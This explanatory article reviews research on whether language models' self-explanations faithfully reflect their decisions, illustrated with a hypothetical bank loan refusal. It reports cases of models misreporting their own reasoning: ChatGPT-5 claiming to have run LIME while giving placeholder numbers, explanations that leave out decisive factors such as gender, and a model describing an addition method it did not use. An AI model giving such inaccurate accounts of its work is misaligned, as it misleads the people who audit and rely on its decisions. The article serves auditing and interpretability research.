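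A check can also be real even if it leaves the answer unchanged. A proofreader who finds no errors changes nothing, but would have corrected an error if there had been one. To test whether a check works, researchers have to introduce an error and see whether the model catches it.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered numbers in the earlier steps of a model's reasoning while leaving a correct self-check in place. The model sometimes followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong one.

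They also scored individual steps by altering each one and measuring the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two changes. On a set of mathematics problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a 2026 model, scored 0.005 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues found that these idle steps were scattered among steps that mattered, and that later steps mattered more on average. This fits poorly with the idea that steps after the midpoint don't matter. The two research groups tested different models in different ways, so both patterns may occur.

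### When written reasoning does real work

Models depend most on written reasoning when they cannot solve a problem in one go. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Models did little better than chance without writing anything down. When they counted in writing, a probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer stayed around 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. The answer could not have been settled earlier because it depended on a count the model was still writing out.

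On easier tasks, Xu and colleagues could read a rough signal of the answer early, which they attribute to pattern matching rather than a worked-out plan. Cox and colleagues' logic questions fall somewhere in between. Written reasoning raised one model's accuracy on those questions (Gemma 2 9B) from 65% to 90%, and early probes did worst on them.

Written reasoning probably helps determine a model's answer if the model fails without it and changes its answer when someone alters it, but it may still leave out other influences. The bank could force its model to decide before any reasoning and again after each sentence, once with the applicant's real postcode and once with another. If the two decisions already differed before any reasoning, the argument about affordability came too late to explain the difference. If they differed only after several sentences, the postcode, though never mentioned,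 might have led the model to write more harshly about the applicant's income, and those sentences might have produced the refusal.

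## Why do a model's reasons change when the prompt changes?

When the loan officer and a colleague asked about the same refusal in different words, the bank's model gave income as the reason to one and the card balance to the other. The rewording may have caused the difference, but so may chance, since a model's reasons can vary even when the question doesn't. The colleague might also have asked for a different form of explanation, such as a ranking of the applicant's details or the smallest change that would have led to approval. Or one of them might have asked for reasons before the decision and the other after it.

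A ranking and a smallest change are answers to different questions, so they can differ without contradicting each other. A model that refuses an applicant in one conversation and approves him in another should give different reasons, so the bank has to check that the decision stayed the same before comparing explanations.

### Does asking for reasons change the decision?

Asking a model to explain its choice often changes the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) gave three models 90 sets of prompts from an experiment on affordable housing. Each model made its choices first without an explanation, then with one after the choice, then with one before it. The table shows how often the explained choices matched the unexplained ones.

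| Model | Choice, then explanation | Explanation, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Gemma 3 changed about a third of its choices when it explained before choosing. Phi-4 changed a fifth of its choices even when the explanation came after the choice, so the text of the explanation can't have caused those changes. Either the request for an explanation affected the choice, or Phi-4's choices vary by chance. Averages can hide such changes. When Phi-4 explained first, 15.3% of its answers moved down the scale and 14.4% moved up, so its mean answer hardly shifted.

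Reasoning models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared the choices models made between risky options when they gave no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical argument. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made much the same choices in all three cases. The choices of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think changed significantly, but only when the prompt asked for a mathematical argument.

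Whether a vision-language model answers or explains first can change its accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) had two small models match a caption to one of two images, and varied only that order. Explaining first raised Qwen-2.5-VL's accuracy from 42.5% to 71.5% when the first image was correct, but lowered it from 82.5% to 55.5% when the second was correct.

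An explanation that changes the answer has had a causal effect on it. Large differences like these therefore don't suggest that the explanations are causally unconnected to the answers, although Liang and colleagues interpret them that way. Some of the gap may also come from formatting. Qwen-2.5-VL strayed from the required format more often when it explained first, which made its answers harder for software to extract.

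The bank could keep the decision fixed by having the model decide first, then asking for reasons in several separate copies of that conversation. Asking afterwards probably wouldn't make the explanations much less faithful, since Siegel and colleagues found that explaining first did not make them more faithful.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) carried out the first systematic search for contradictory explanations in *Make Up Your Mind!*. They examined a neural network that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each judgement. They took one of its explanations and wrote statements that contradicted it, for example by deleting the word "not". They then used a second network, trained to work backwards from explanations, to propose new sentences that might lead the original network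 to give one of those statements. They gave the new sentences to the original network to see what it wrote.

One item described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. The network judged that he was outside in the snow, because "Snowboarding is done outside." When the new sentence said only that he was outside, the network judged this a contradiction, because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

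Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs, or 540 without duplicates. In a manual check of 100 pairs, 82% of the new sentences were realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions and a success rate of about 4.5%. This rate doesn't estimate how often users would meet a contradiction, because the researchers were deliberately searching for them. When they looked through examples by hand, they found none. But the search counted only exact matches with the statements they had written, so it missed contradictions that were worded differently.

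Like the reversed questions about books and rivers, these pairs go beyond rewording, since they contain different questions about the same scene. A contradiction between two explanations shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that says an image contains a dog when asked about animals, but no dog when asked about huskies. The model may have detected the dog while processing one question but not the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the model's perception.

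Something similar is probably true of the snowboarding case. The network wrote its explanation first, and another component chose the judgement from that explanation alone, so the false statement about snowboarding led to the wrong judgement.

### Three prompts for the same records

A more recent experiment is closer to what happened at the bank. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked models whether two database records described the same thing, such as two listings for a camera. They used ten datasets and three models: Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With each answer, the model had to score how much each field, such as the camera's model name or sensor, had contributed to it.

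The researchers used three styles of prompt: a plain description of the task, a description with a request for intermediate reasoning steps, and one with ten solved examples and their explanations. They ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of fields in the same order. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half.

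For Claude and Llama, tau between prompt styles was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6, so two prompts put roughly 80% of the pairs in the same order. Chance probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers turned off random sampling and their results varied little between runs. But each prompt also produced its own answer about whether the records matched, and where those answers differed, the scores may have differed for good reason.

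Changing the form of the explanation made agreement worse. When models scored individual words instead of whole fields, the word scores often implied a field ranking almost unrelated to the one the models gave directly. The researchers also asked for a counterfactual that would reverse the answer, and checked whether it changed the fields with high scores. For ChatGPT-5, the fields that the counterfactual changed accounted for 72% to 78% of the total score, compared with 28% to 43% for Claude and 6% to 34% for Llama. This measure favors counterfactuals that change many fields, since one that changed every field would get 100%.

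Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated their scores, and collected 20 replies from each. Llama's stated method changed from one record to the next, and included the similarity of word meanings, overlapping words and alphabetical distance. ChatGPT-5's replies usually stated that it had run LIME, an established method that makes many altered copies of an input, collects the model's prediction for each and fits a simple formula to the results. It supplied the equations but had made no such copies, and several replies described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

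Claude described the same rule all 20 times, with positive scores for fields that differed, negative scores for fields that matched, and larger scores for more distinctive fields. It also wrote that it had not run LIME. Yet its rankings agreed less across prompts than ChatGPT-5's. A model can describe its method consistently while its results depend on the prompt. Claude's description might be accurate, and researchers could check whether the signs of its scores follow the rule.

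The form of a request can also make explanations look better than they are. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models label film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit each text just enough to change the model's own label. An edit counted as faithful if the model changed its label when given the edited text. They asked for the edits in three ways: in a new conversation, in the conversation where the model had chosen its label, or with an extra step in which the model first named the evidence for its label.

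Staying in the same conversation worked best in 12 of the 20 model-task combinations. Naming the evidence first led to smaller edits that better matched the words human annotators had marked as important, but those edits changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that such edits reflect the structure of the prompt rather than what drives the model's decision. A reader who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones.

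### Similar wording, different questions

Two requests can look like rewordings of each other and still have different correct answers. A small single-author study, *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), shows how much this can matter. It asked two Claude models 30 estimation questions, each with a misleading figure given first. One prompt, for instance, included the claim that some sources put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the true number. The models also had to list anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate, either before or after estimating.

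The author had predicted that models would mention the misleading figure more often before committing to an estimate than after. They mentioned it 100% of the time before and 99.4% after, so the order made almost no difference. In a second experiment, the author instead asked the models what had actually changed the estimate. Mentions fell to 8.9% before the estimate and 5.0% after it.

Both sets of replies could be largely correct, because a misleading figure could bias an estimate even if it didn't bias this one, and most of the estimates had not moved towards it. When asked about actual influence, the models named the figure in 10 of the 24 responses where the estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, and in 15 of the 336 where it hadn't. This suggests that the replies contain some real information, but the evidence is limited. The scoring rule also changed along with the question, and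 when some of the replies were scored under the old, looser rule, they no longer distinguished the cases where the figure had mattered.

Text unrelated to the task can also change what a model reports. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model had to rate its own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One available tool had no effect, but it was described as clearing built-up strain and resetting the model to a neutral state.

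After using this tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none completed the job. A tool with a neutral description lowered ratings by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the tools could have been due to chance. Most of the drop came from the first tool's description, which lowered ratings by 1.29 points even when the tool returned a neutral message. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still gave lower ratings when the prompt told them to ignore such language. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

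Szeider's test of semantic invariance is based on the idea that a faithful report should stay the same if the surrounding language changes but the situation does not. But the language might change the model's internal state, and then a changed report could be accurate. Szeider compares this to a patient who feels less pain after a sugar pill. Whether or not the internal state changed, the model's ratings were an unreliable measure of progress on the job.

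These ratings are only indirect evidence about explanations like the loan officer's, because they are not reasons for a decision. The bank could adapt the test by calling the same review an "affordability check" in some prompts and a "fraud check" in others. If the model refused the applicant every time but cited his debts under one name and inconsistencies in his form under the other, the name would have affected the explanation. It might also have affected how the model reached the refusal.

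### Stable reasons can be wrong

In the caption-matching experiment, LLaVA-1.5 nearly always picked the first image. When the second image was correct, the model chose the same image before and after explaining 98.7% of the time, but it was right 0.8% of the time.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested whether stable explanations name the right factors, using two tasks. In one, a model matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 details such as age and financial goals, to one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as personal data or an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards. After each decision, the model ranked the three factors it said had influenced it most.

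The researchers compared 13 ways of asking for the three factors. Twelve let the model describe the factors in its own words, and one made it choose from a fixed list of names. The researchers then repeated identical queries and measured what share of the three positions in the ranking changed. The fixed list reduced that share from 0.929 to 0.235 in the advisor task and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the risk task.

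Much of that improvement comes from how the researchers counted changes. If a model wrote "age" once and "the client's stage of life" the next time, they counted that as a change in the free-form version. Even with fixed names, almost a quarter of the positions changed when the prompt stayed the same.

To find out whether the named factors mattered, Pawar and colleagues gave each factor two scores. The **necessity** score is the share of trials in which changing only that factor changes the decision. The **sufficiency** score is the share in which the decision stays the same when the model sees only that factor. Suppose the model refuses a loan, but approves it in all three trials where the bank changes only the postcode. The postcode's necessity is then 1. If the bank hides everything except the original postcode and the model refuses in two of three trials, the postcode's sufficiency is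 0.67.

To test whether a detail was necessary in the advisor task, the researchers replaced it with the most different valid value. In the risk task, they deleted the risky passage. To test sufficiency, they marked the client's other 17 details as unknown or removed the other risky passages, but kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request. Each score came from three trials. They tested eight models: three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, with each level counted as a separate model.

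| Average across the eight models | Advisors: necessity | Advisors: sufficiency | Risk: necessity | Risk: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the stated ranking and the scores | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Responses in which an unnamed factor outscored the weakest named one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked its three factors in the same order as their scores, and random rankings would average 0. The explanations therefore contained some information about what mattered. In the advisor task, the details that models named more often across all clients also tended to have higher average necessity (a correlation of 0.903). But for individual clients, more than half the explanations left out a detail that scored higher than one they included.

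The 57.6% figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from comparing the weakest of three named details with the strongest of 15 others, and with only three trials per score, one of those 15 could score higher by luck. The risk task had far fewer unnamed factors, which partly explains its lower rates. As a set, the named details still had a slightly higher average necessity (0.584) than the three highest-scoring details the model left out (0.561).

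The limit of three factors does not fully explain the omissions. In a smaller test, the researchers had GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, rank every factor for 40 clients. In 55% of the rankings, a factor below third place had a higher necessity score than one of the top three.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors but did not steadily improve how it ordered them. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a detail with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The correlation between its ranking and necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at the medium setting, then fell to 0.353. Prompting models to check or revise their explanations did not consistently improve the results.

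GPT-5.4's explanations were also very similar across the four reasoning settings. When two settings named the same details, they nearly always put them in the same order, with an average agreement of 0.936. Consistent explanations can still be wrong, so an auditor who saw only that agreement might conclude too quickly that the explanations were reliable. Training a model to give consistent explanations could also teach it to repeat the same mistake.

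Necessity scores also depend on how drastic the change is. In the risk task, the top-ranked factor had a necessity of 0.706 when the researchers replaced its passage with one from a contrasting category, and 0.311 when they used another passage of the same kind. All the clients and prompts were artificial, and the researchers have not released them, so others cannot repeat the test exactly.

### When rewording makes little difference

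Some experiments found that rewording hardly matters. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked models for three forms of explanation: an edit that would reverse the answer, a list of the words that mattered most, and a copy of the text with those words blanked out. They gave the edited or blanked-out text back to the model in a new conversation. An edit passed if the answer reversed, and a list or blanked-out copy passed if the model could no longer answer.

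The researchers varied the prompts they used to get both answers and explanations from Llama 2 70B. Some prompts asked what "you" would say and others what "a human" would say. Some also named the target answer, while others asked only for the opposite. The share of explanations that passed barely changed. The main exception was multiple-choice questions, where "the opposite" could mean several answers.

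The form of explanation mattered much more. Llama 2's edits were faithful only for film reviews. Its word lists were faithful only when the task was to judge whether a text supports a claim or to say where people are in a simple story. For film reviews, edits were most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B, and blanked-out copies for Falcon 40B.

Other studies' overall findings also held when the prompts or sampling changed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* varied its prompts and reached the same conclusions about the usefulness of explanations. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that turning on random sampling made little difference to its overall results. In the experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues, larger models made more faithful edits whichever way the researchers asked.

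These findings concern overall rates, so they are compatible with the unstable rankings in the entity-resolution study. Two prompts could each produce faithful explanations 60% of the time and still lead to different explanations in many individual cases, just as Phi-4's average answer held steady while nearly 30% of its choices changed. Madsen and colleagues tried different wordings on only one model, which is now old. Their result suggests that a researcher who picks one sensible wording will not get a misleading overall rate, at least for a model like that one, but the loan officer can't use it to determine whether a colleague would have received the same reason.

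### When both reasons are true

Two different explanations can both be correct if a decision had more than one adequate reason. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, formalized this for programs that follow logical rules. They define a sufficient reason as a set of an applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the applicant's other characteristics are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any one of them were dropped.

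In their example, a college admits anyone who passes its entrance exam and has at least one of a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are not high. He has two sufficient reasons for admission: the exam with his work experience, and the exam with his earlier application. One explanation could mention his work experience and another his earlier application, and both would be true.

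Passing the exam is part of both reasons, so it is necessary, and Greg would be rejected without it. The complete reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and either has work experience or has applied before. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason. Susan, a first-time applicant with high grades and no work experience, was admitted because she passed the exam and has high grades.

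*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes an applicant who was rejected after failing both the essay and the interview. Those two failures were enough for rejection, but so was the combination of the failed interview, a low test score and middling grades. A better essay alone would not have helped.

Changing one factor at a time can miss reasons like these. Greg would still get in without his work experience, so its necessity score would be 0. If the college saw only his work experience, it probably wouldn't admit him without an exam result, so the sufficiency score would also be low. Yet his work experience is part of a genuine reason for admitting him. Some of the details that scored poorly in the advisor task may also have mattered in combination with others.

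Language models don't have rules that anyone can read, and on subjective questions the reasons may be even harder to separate. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that people often give different but valid explanations when judging whether a post is hate speech, so comparing a model's explanation with a single reference answer can be unfair.

The bank can still look for overlapping reasons by changing several details together. Suppose its model refuses applicants from certain postcodes if they either earn less than £35,000 or owe money on a card. The applicant lives in one of those postcodes, earns £31,000 and has card debt. Raising his income to £40,000 or clearing the debt would not be enough on its own, because the other reason for refusal would remain. Doing both would get him approved. The officer who heard about income and the colleague who heard about the card balance would each know part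 of the reason, but neither would know that the model would have approved the loan if he had lived outside those postcodes.

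## Which tests detect these failures, and what can the tests not show?

Suppose an auditor collects the refusals written by the bank's model and wants to know whether the explanations have any of the three failures. The table lists tests for each failure, and the last column gives a common false alarm, where an explanation does badly on the test without having the failure.

| Failure | Test | Access needed | Typical false alarm |
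|---|---|---|---|
| Length illusion | Ask readers how complete short and long explanations seem | The explanations and some readers | Readers prefer the longer text because its reasons are better |
| Length illusion | At several lengths, compare mentions of factors that did and did not change the answer (the phi-CCT and similar scores) | Repeated runs on edited inputs | The explanation expresses the deciding factor in other words |
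| Post-hoc coherence | Change cited and uncited factors (necessity and sufficiency scores, concept-level tests) | Repeated runs on edited inputs | The edit tips a decision that was already close |
| Post-hoc coherence | CC-SHAP | Output probabilities | The explanation has to describe details that the answer did not depend on |
| Post-hoc coherence | Both-answers measure | Output probabilities | The explanation correctly reports a weak reason |
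| Post-hoc coherence | Self-consistent sufficiency | Repeated runs | The explanation leaves out background facts that all the real cases share |
| Post-hoc coherence | Early answers and probes | Control of the chain of thought, or activations | The model leaned towards an answer early but could still have changed it |
| Cross-prompt inconsistency | Reword the request and repeat each wording | Repeated runs | Chance, or a decision with two true reasons |

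Simulatability gain measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. It is not in the table because any of the three failures could cause a low gain.

The auditor's access to the model limits which tests they can run. Any customer can run it repeatedly on edited applications, but the supplier may not release output probabilities, and reading activations usually requires a copy of the model.

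### Do the same inputs drive the answer and the explanation?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that if an explanation is faithful, each word in the question should have a similar relative influence on the explanation and on the answer. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares these influences.

The test measures each input word's contribution to the answer with a Shapley value. This is the average change in the answer's probability when the model sees the word instead of a blank, taken over many combinations of the other words. The test divides each value by the sum of all the absolute values to get the word's share. It then calculates the input words' shares for each word of the explanation and averages them across the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the shares for the answer and the average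 shares for the explanation. It is 1 if the proportions match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to run in opposite directions.

For the refused loan, the shares might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Postcode | Income | Card balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in producing the refusal | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share in producing the explanation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

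The score is (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.735 × 0.678) ≈ 0.44. The denominator is the product of the two rows' lengths as vectors. The postcode dominated the refusal but contributed little to the explanation.

CC-SHAP doesn't require anyone to write edited questions or judge whether an explanation mentions something. Its scores also hardly changed when Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on seven models, while the results of other tests varied widely because the models wrote different explanations each time. However, CC-SHAP is slow, taking about four minutes per example.

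Models trained to chat usually scored higher than their base versions. On pairs of sentences, for instance, explanations written after the answer averaged −0.08 for the base Mistral 7B and 0.18 for the chat version. Even the higher figure is low, and the researchers found no clear relationship between scores and model size.

The score has a serious weakness because it depends only on which inputs influenced the explanation, not on what the explanation states. Suppose the postcode led the model both to refuse the loan and to write more harshly about the applicant's income. The postcode would then have a large share in both rows, and the explanation would score well without mentioning it. In *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) also criticise such tests for not directly assessing the text.

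The result also depends on the measure used to compare the two rows. In the invented example, the order of importance for the refusal is postcode, income, card balance, while for the explanation it is income, card balance, postcode. The rank correlation between these orders is −0.5, which looks much worse than a cosine similarity of 0.44.

*Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies both comparisons to more than 23,000 multiple-choice decisions by two small Llama models. It uses five explanations of each decision and replaces Shapley values with LIME, which needs less compute. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the worst of the five explanations averaged 0.077 by cosine similarity and the best averaged 0.087. By rank correlation, the worst averaged 0.051 and the best 0.318.

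Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, concluded that rank correlation is better at telling good explanations from bad ones. An earlier study had reached the same conclusion with fewer model families and fewer ways of measuring importance. But a wide gap between the highest and lowest of five scores is weak evidence for this, since noise alone would make them differ.

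The scores also barely depended on whether the model's answer was right. For the same model and questions, rank correlation averaged 0.186 for right answers and 0.182 for wrong ones. So a doctor or loan officer could not use a high score as a sign that the answer is correct.

### Does the explanation support one answer or both?

A reason that fits two opposite answers equally well does not explain why a model chose one of them. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 cites a hotel review's very positive language to explain both why the review is genuine and why it is fake.

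Their measure compares the model's odds for its own answer with and without the explanation in the prompt:

score = log(odds given the question and the explanation) − log(odds given the question alone).

A positive score means the explanation moved the model towards its answer, and a negative score means it moved the model away. Suppose the bank's model gives refusal a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If adding the explanation raises the probability to 90%, the odds become 9 to 1 and the score is about 0.81, using natural logarithms. If adding it instead lowers the probability to 60%, the score is about −0.98.

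Zhao and Daumé trained three small open models to spot fake reviews, then scored the models' explanations for consistency. The share of explanations that scored below zero was 62% for Yi-1.5, 75% for Llama 2 and 86% for Mistral. Zhao and Daumé infer that these explanations are inconsistent and therefore unfaithful.

That inference is too strong. An explanation of a review gives the model no new facts, because the model has already read the review. If it took the positive language into account the first time, a correct report of this might leave the odds unchanged or lower them a little.

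The training may also have affected the scores. The models had learned to classify a review from its text alone, so an extra paragraph of analysis could have disrupted their predictions, whatever it contained. Mistral's average score on hotel reviews was −5.6, meaning its own explanations typically divided the odds of its answer by about 270. The content of two or three ordinary reasons seems unlikely to cause so large a drop by itself.

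The wording of the prompt also affects how explanations rank. Zhao and Daumé ranked the explanations using three prompt formats and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau. Their estimates ran from about 0.2 to 0.6, so two formats put roughly 60% to 80% of pairs of explanations in the same order. They consider this relatively robust, but an individual explanation's rank could still change substantially between formats. The measure is probably more useful for comparing several explanations of one decision than for declaring any of them unfaithful. So far it covers only questions with two possible answers.

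### Changing whole ideas instead of single words

The word-insertion test described earlier adds odd adjectives to a question and then evaluates the explanation of the altered question. People who rely on explanations usually care about larger factors in the original case, such as an applicant's age or a patient's symptoms.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never gender.

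To search for such cases systematically, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions that changed or removed one concept at a time. They collected 50 responses to each version from the model under test. They then gave every concept two scores. The first is its actual effect on the answers:

effect = Σ *p*(new) × ln[*p*(new) / *p*(old)],

where *p*(old) and *p*(new) are the probabilities of each possible answer before and after the change. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For the nurses, swapping the genders gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The second score is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered, which for gender was 0.

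A model's overall score is the correlation between the two, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that had large effects. The table gives the results for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
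| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong. These models are also now well behind the best available.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with measurements. The models were asked which man is generally incompetent. All three nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. His action was still just as ambiguous, so the references to wealth must have contributed to the earlier refusal to choose. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety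 training that makes models avoid potentially harmful judgements.

A medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), yet none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all the explanations mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A correlation can be misleading when the concepts being tested barely affect the model's answers. In the bake sale question, all three concepts had an effect of just 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was almost nothing for its explanations to get right or wrong. It still scored 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. Much of that score probably comes from the statistical method, which also uses information from the other questions.

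Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing the questions, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. On a loan application, for example, a model might infer an applicant's wealth from the postcode, so deleting the income would have little effect even though wealth still mattered.

### Would the explanation be enough by itself?

Many of these tests look for influences that the tester has thought of in advance. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't require guessing the influences first, so they ask whether an explanation is *sufficient*, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the model's answer.

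In this test, the model answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives the explanation, writes other inputs that could have led to it, and answers those too. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one. Suppose the bank's model explains that it refused the loan because repayments would take too much of the applicant's income. It then invents 20 applicants who fit that description. If it refuses all 20, the explanation looks sufficient. If it approves half of them, something the explanation leaves out must have helped decide the original case.

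The result depends on which inputs the test includes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's answer can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, if the bank tests the affordability explanation only on applicants from the disfavoured postcodes and the model refuses them all, the explanation passes. When the bank adds applicants from elsewhere who have the same finances, the model approves many of them, so the explanation fails even though neither it nor the model has changed.

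A tester therefore has to choose a range of inputs and state it. Nguyen and colleagues let the model generate the inputs, so the range depends on which cases the model treats as fitting the explanation. They call the result self-consistent sufficiency and consider this setup favourable to the model. The explanations were still generally insufficient, and their scores were only weakly related to model size or accuracy. The scores agreed with those from targeted tests where both applied.

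Letting the model choose the inputs also creates problems. If the explanation ends with "so the application should be refused", the model might invent only hopeless applicants and then refuse them for various reasons. It might also give them the same kind of postcode as the original applicant, which would hide the postcode's role. The bank would do better to draw the range from its real applicants, because those are the people its decisions affect.

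A reasonable explanation can also get a low score, because people leave out facts that everyone involved takes for granted, such as that all applicants are adults. If the invented cases vary those facts, the explanation will look insufficient.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing faithfulness tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare only outputs and do not examine the process that produced the answer. Self-consistency is the agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour on related inputs.

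One part of a model could produce its answers while another produced explanations that happened to agree with them. CC-SHAP gets a little closer to the model's workings by measuring how much each input word contributes to the output, but like the other tests, it does not examine the steps in between. Even examining those steps would not be enough to decide whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody has established how much the computation behind it may differ from the computation behind the answer.

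Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. However, it may not be necessary. In Camburu and colleagues' example of the dog and the husky, a model gave two contradictory explanations that were both faithful, because it had detected the dog only once.

The tests also give conflicting results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran them on the same 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On pairs of sentences, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, always passed two tests of its chain of thought and never passed three others. It hardly ever changed its answer when the researchers edited the text, which some tests count as a pass and others as a failure.

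Such disagreement shows that the tests are not interchangeable. One of them could still be a good measure of faithfulness, but nobody can tell which one without knowing the right verdicts. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), researchers edit facts stored in a model, which gives them grounds for deciding which of two explanations should be the faithful one. They then check whether a test scores that explanation higher. The study found shortcomings in existing tests and recommends avoiding unnatural edits to the input. Its own verdicts are only as reliable as the edits to the model's knowledge, which don't always work.

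How much the objection matters depends on what an explanation claims, and it is decisive when the explanation describes a process. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, but it used a different one. Both methods would give the right answer to most sums, so a tester who only changed the numbers would be unlikely to find the error.

The objection is weaker when an explanation claims that a certain input mattered. If the model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's income, the bank can change the income and see whether the decision changes. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of such effects. Pawar and colleagues are more cautious, presenting their necessity and sufficiency scores as tests of observable behaviour that do not recover a model's internal reasoning. Testing observable behaviour is still enough to show whether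 the applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode.

### Chance, sensitive prompts and weak edits

Tests that edit the input need to separate the effect of the edit from everything else that can change an answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their 2026 opinion paper that existing tests fail to do this because they don't account for random variation and sensitivity to the prompt. A model may also ignore the input and answer from memory. Some models still classify a review as positive or negative after a tester removes every word that expresses an opinion. Unnatural edits can cause other odd behaviour, such as a refusal to answer.

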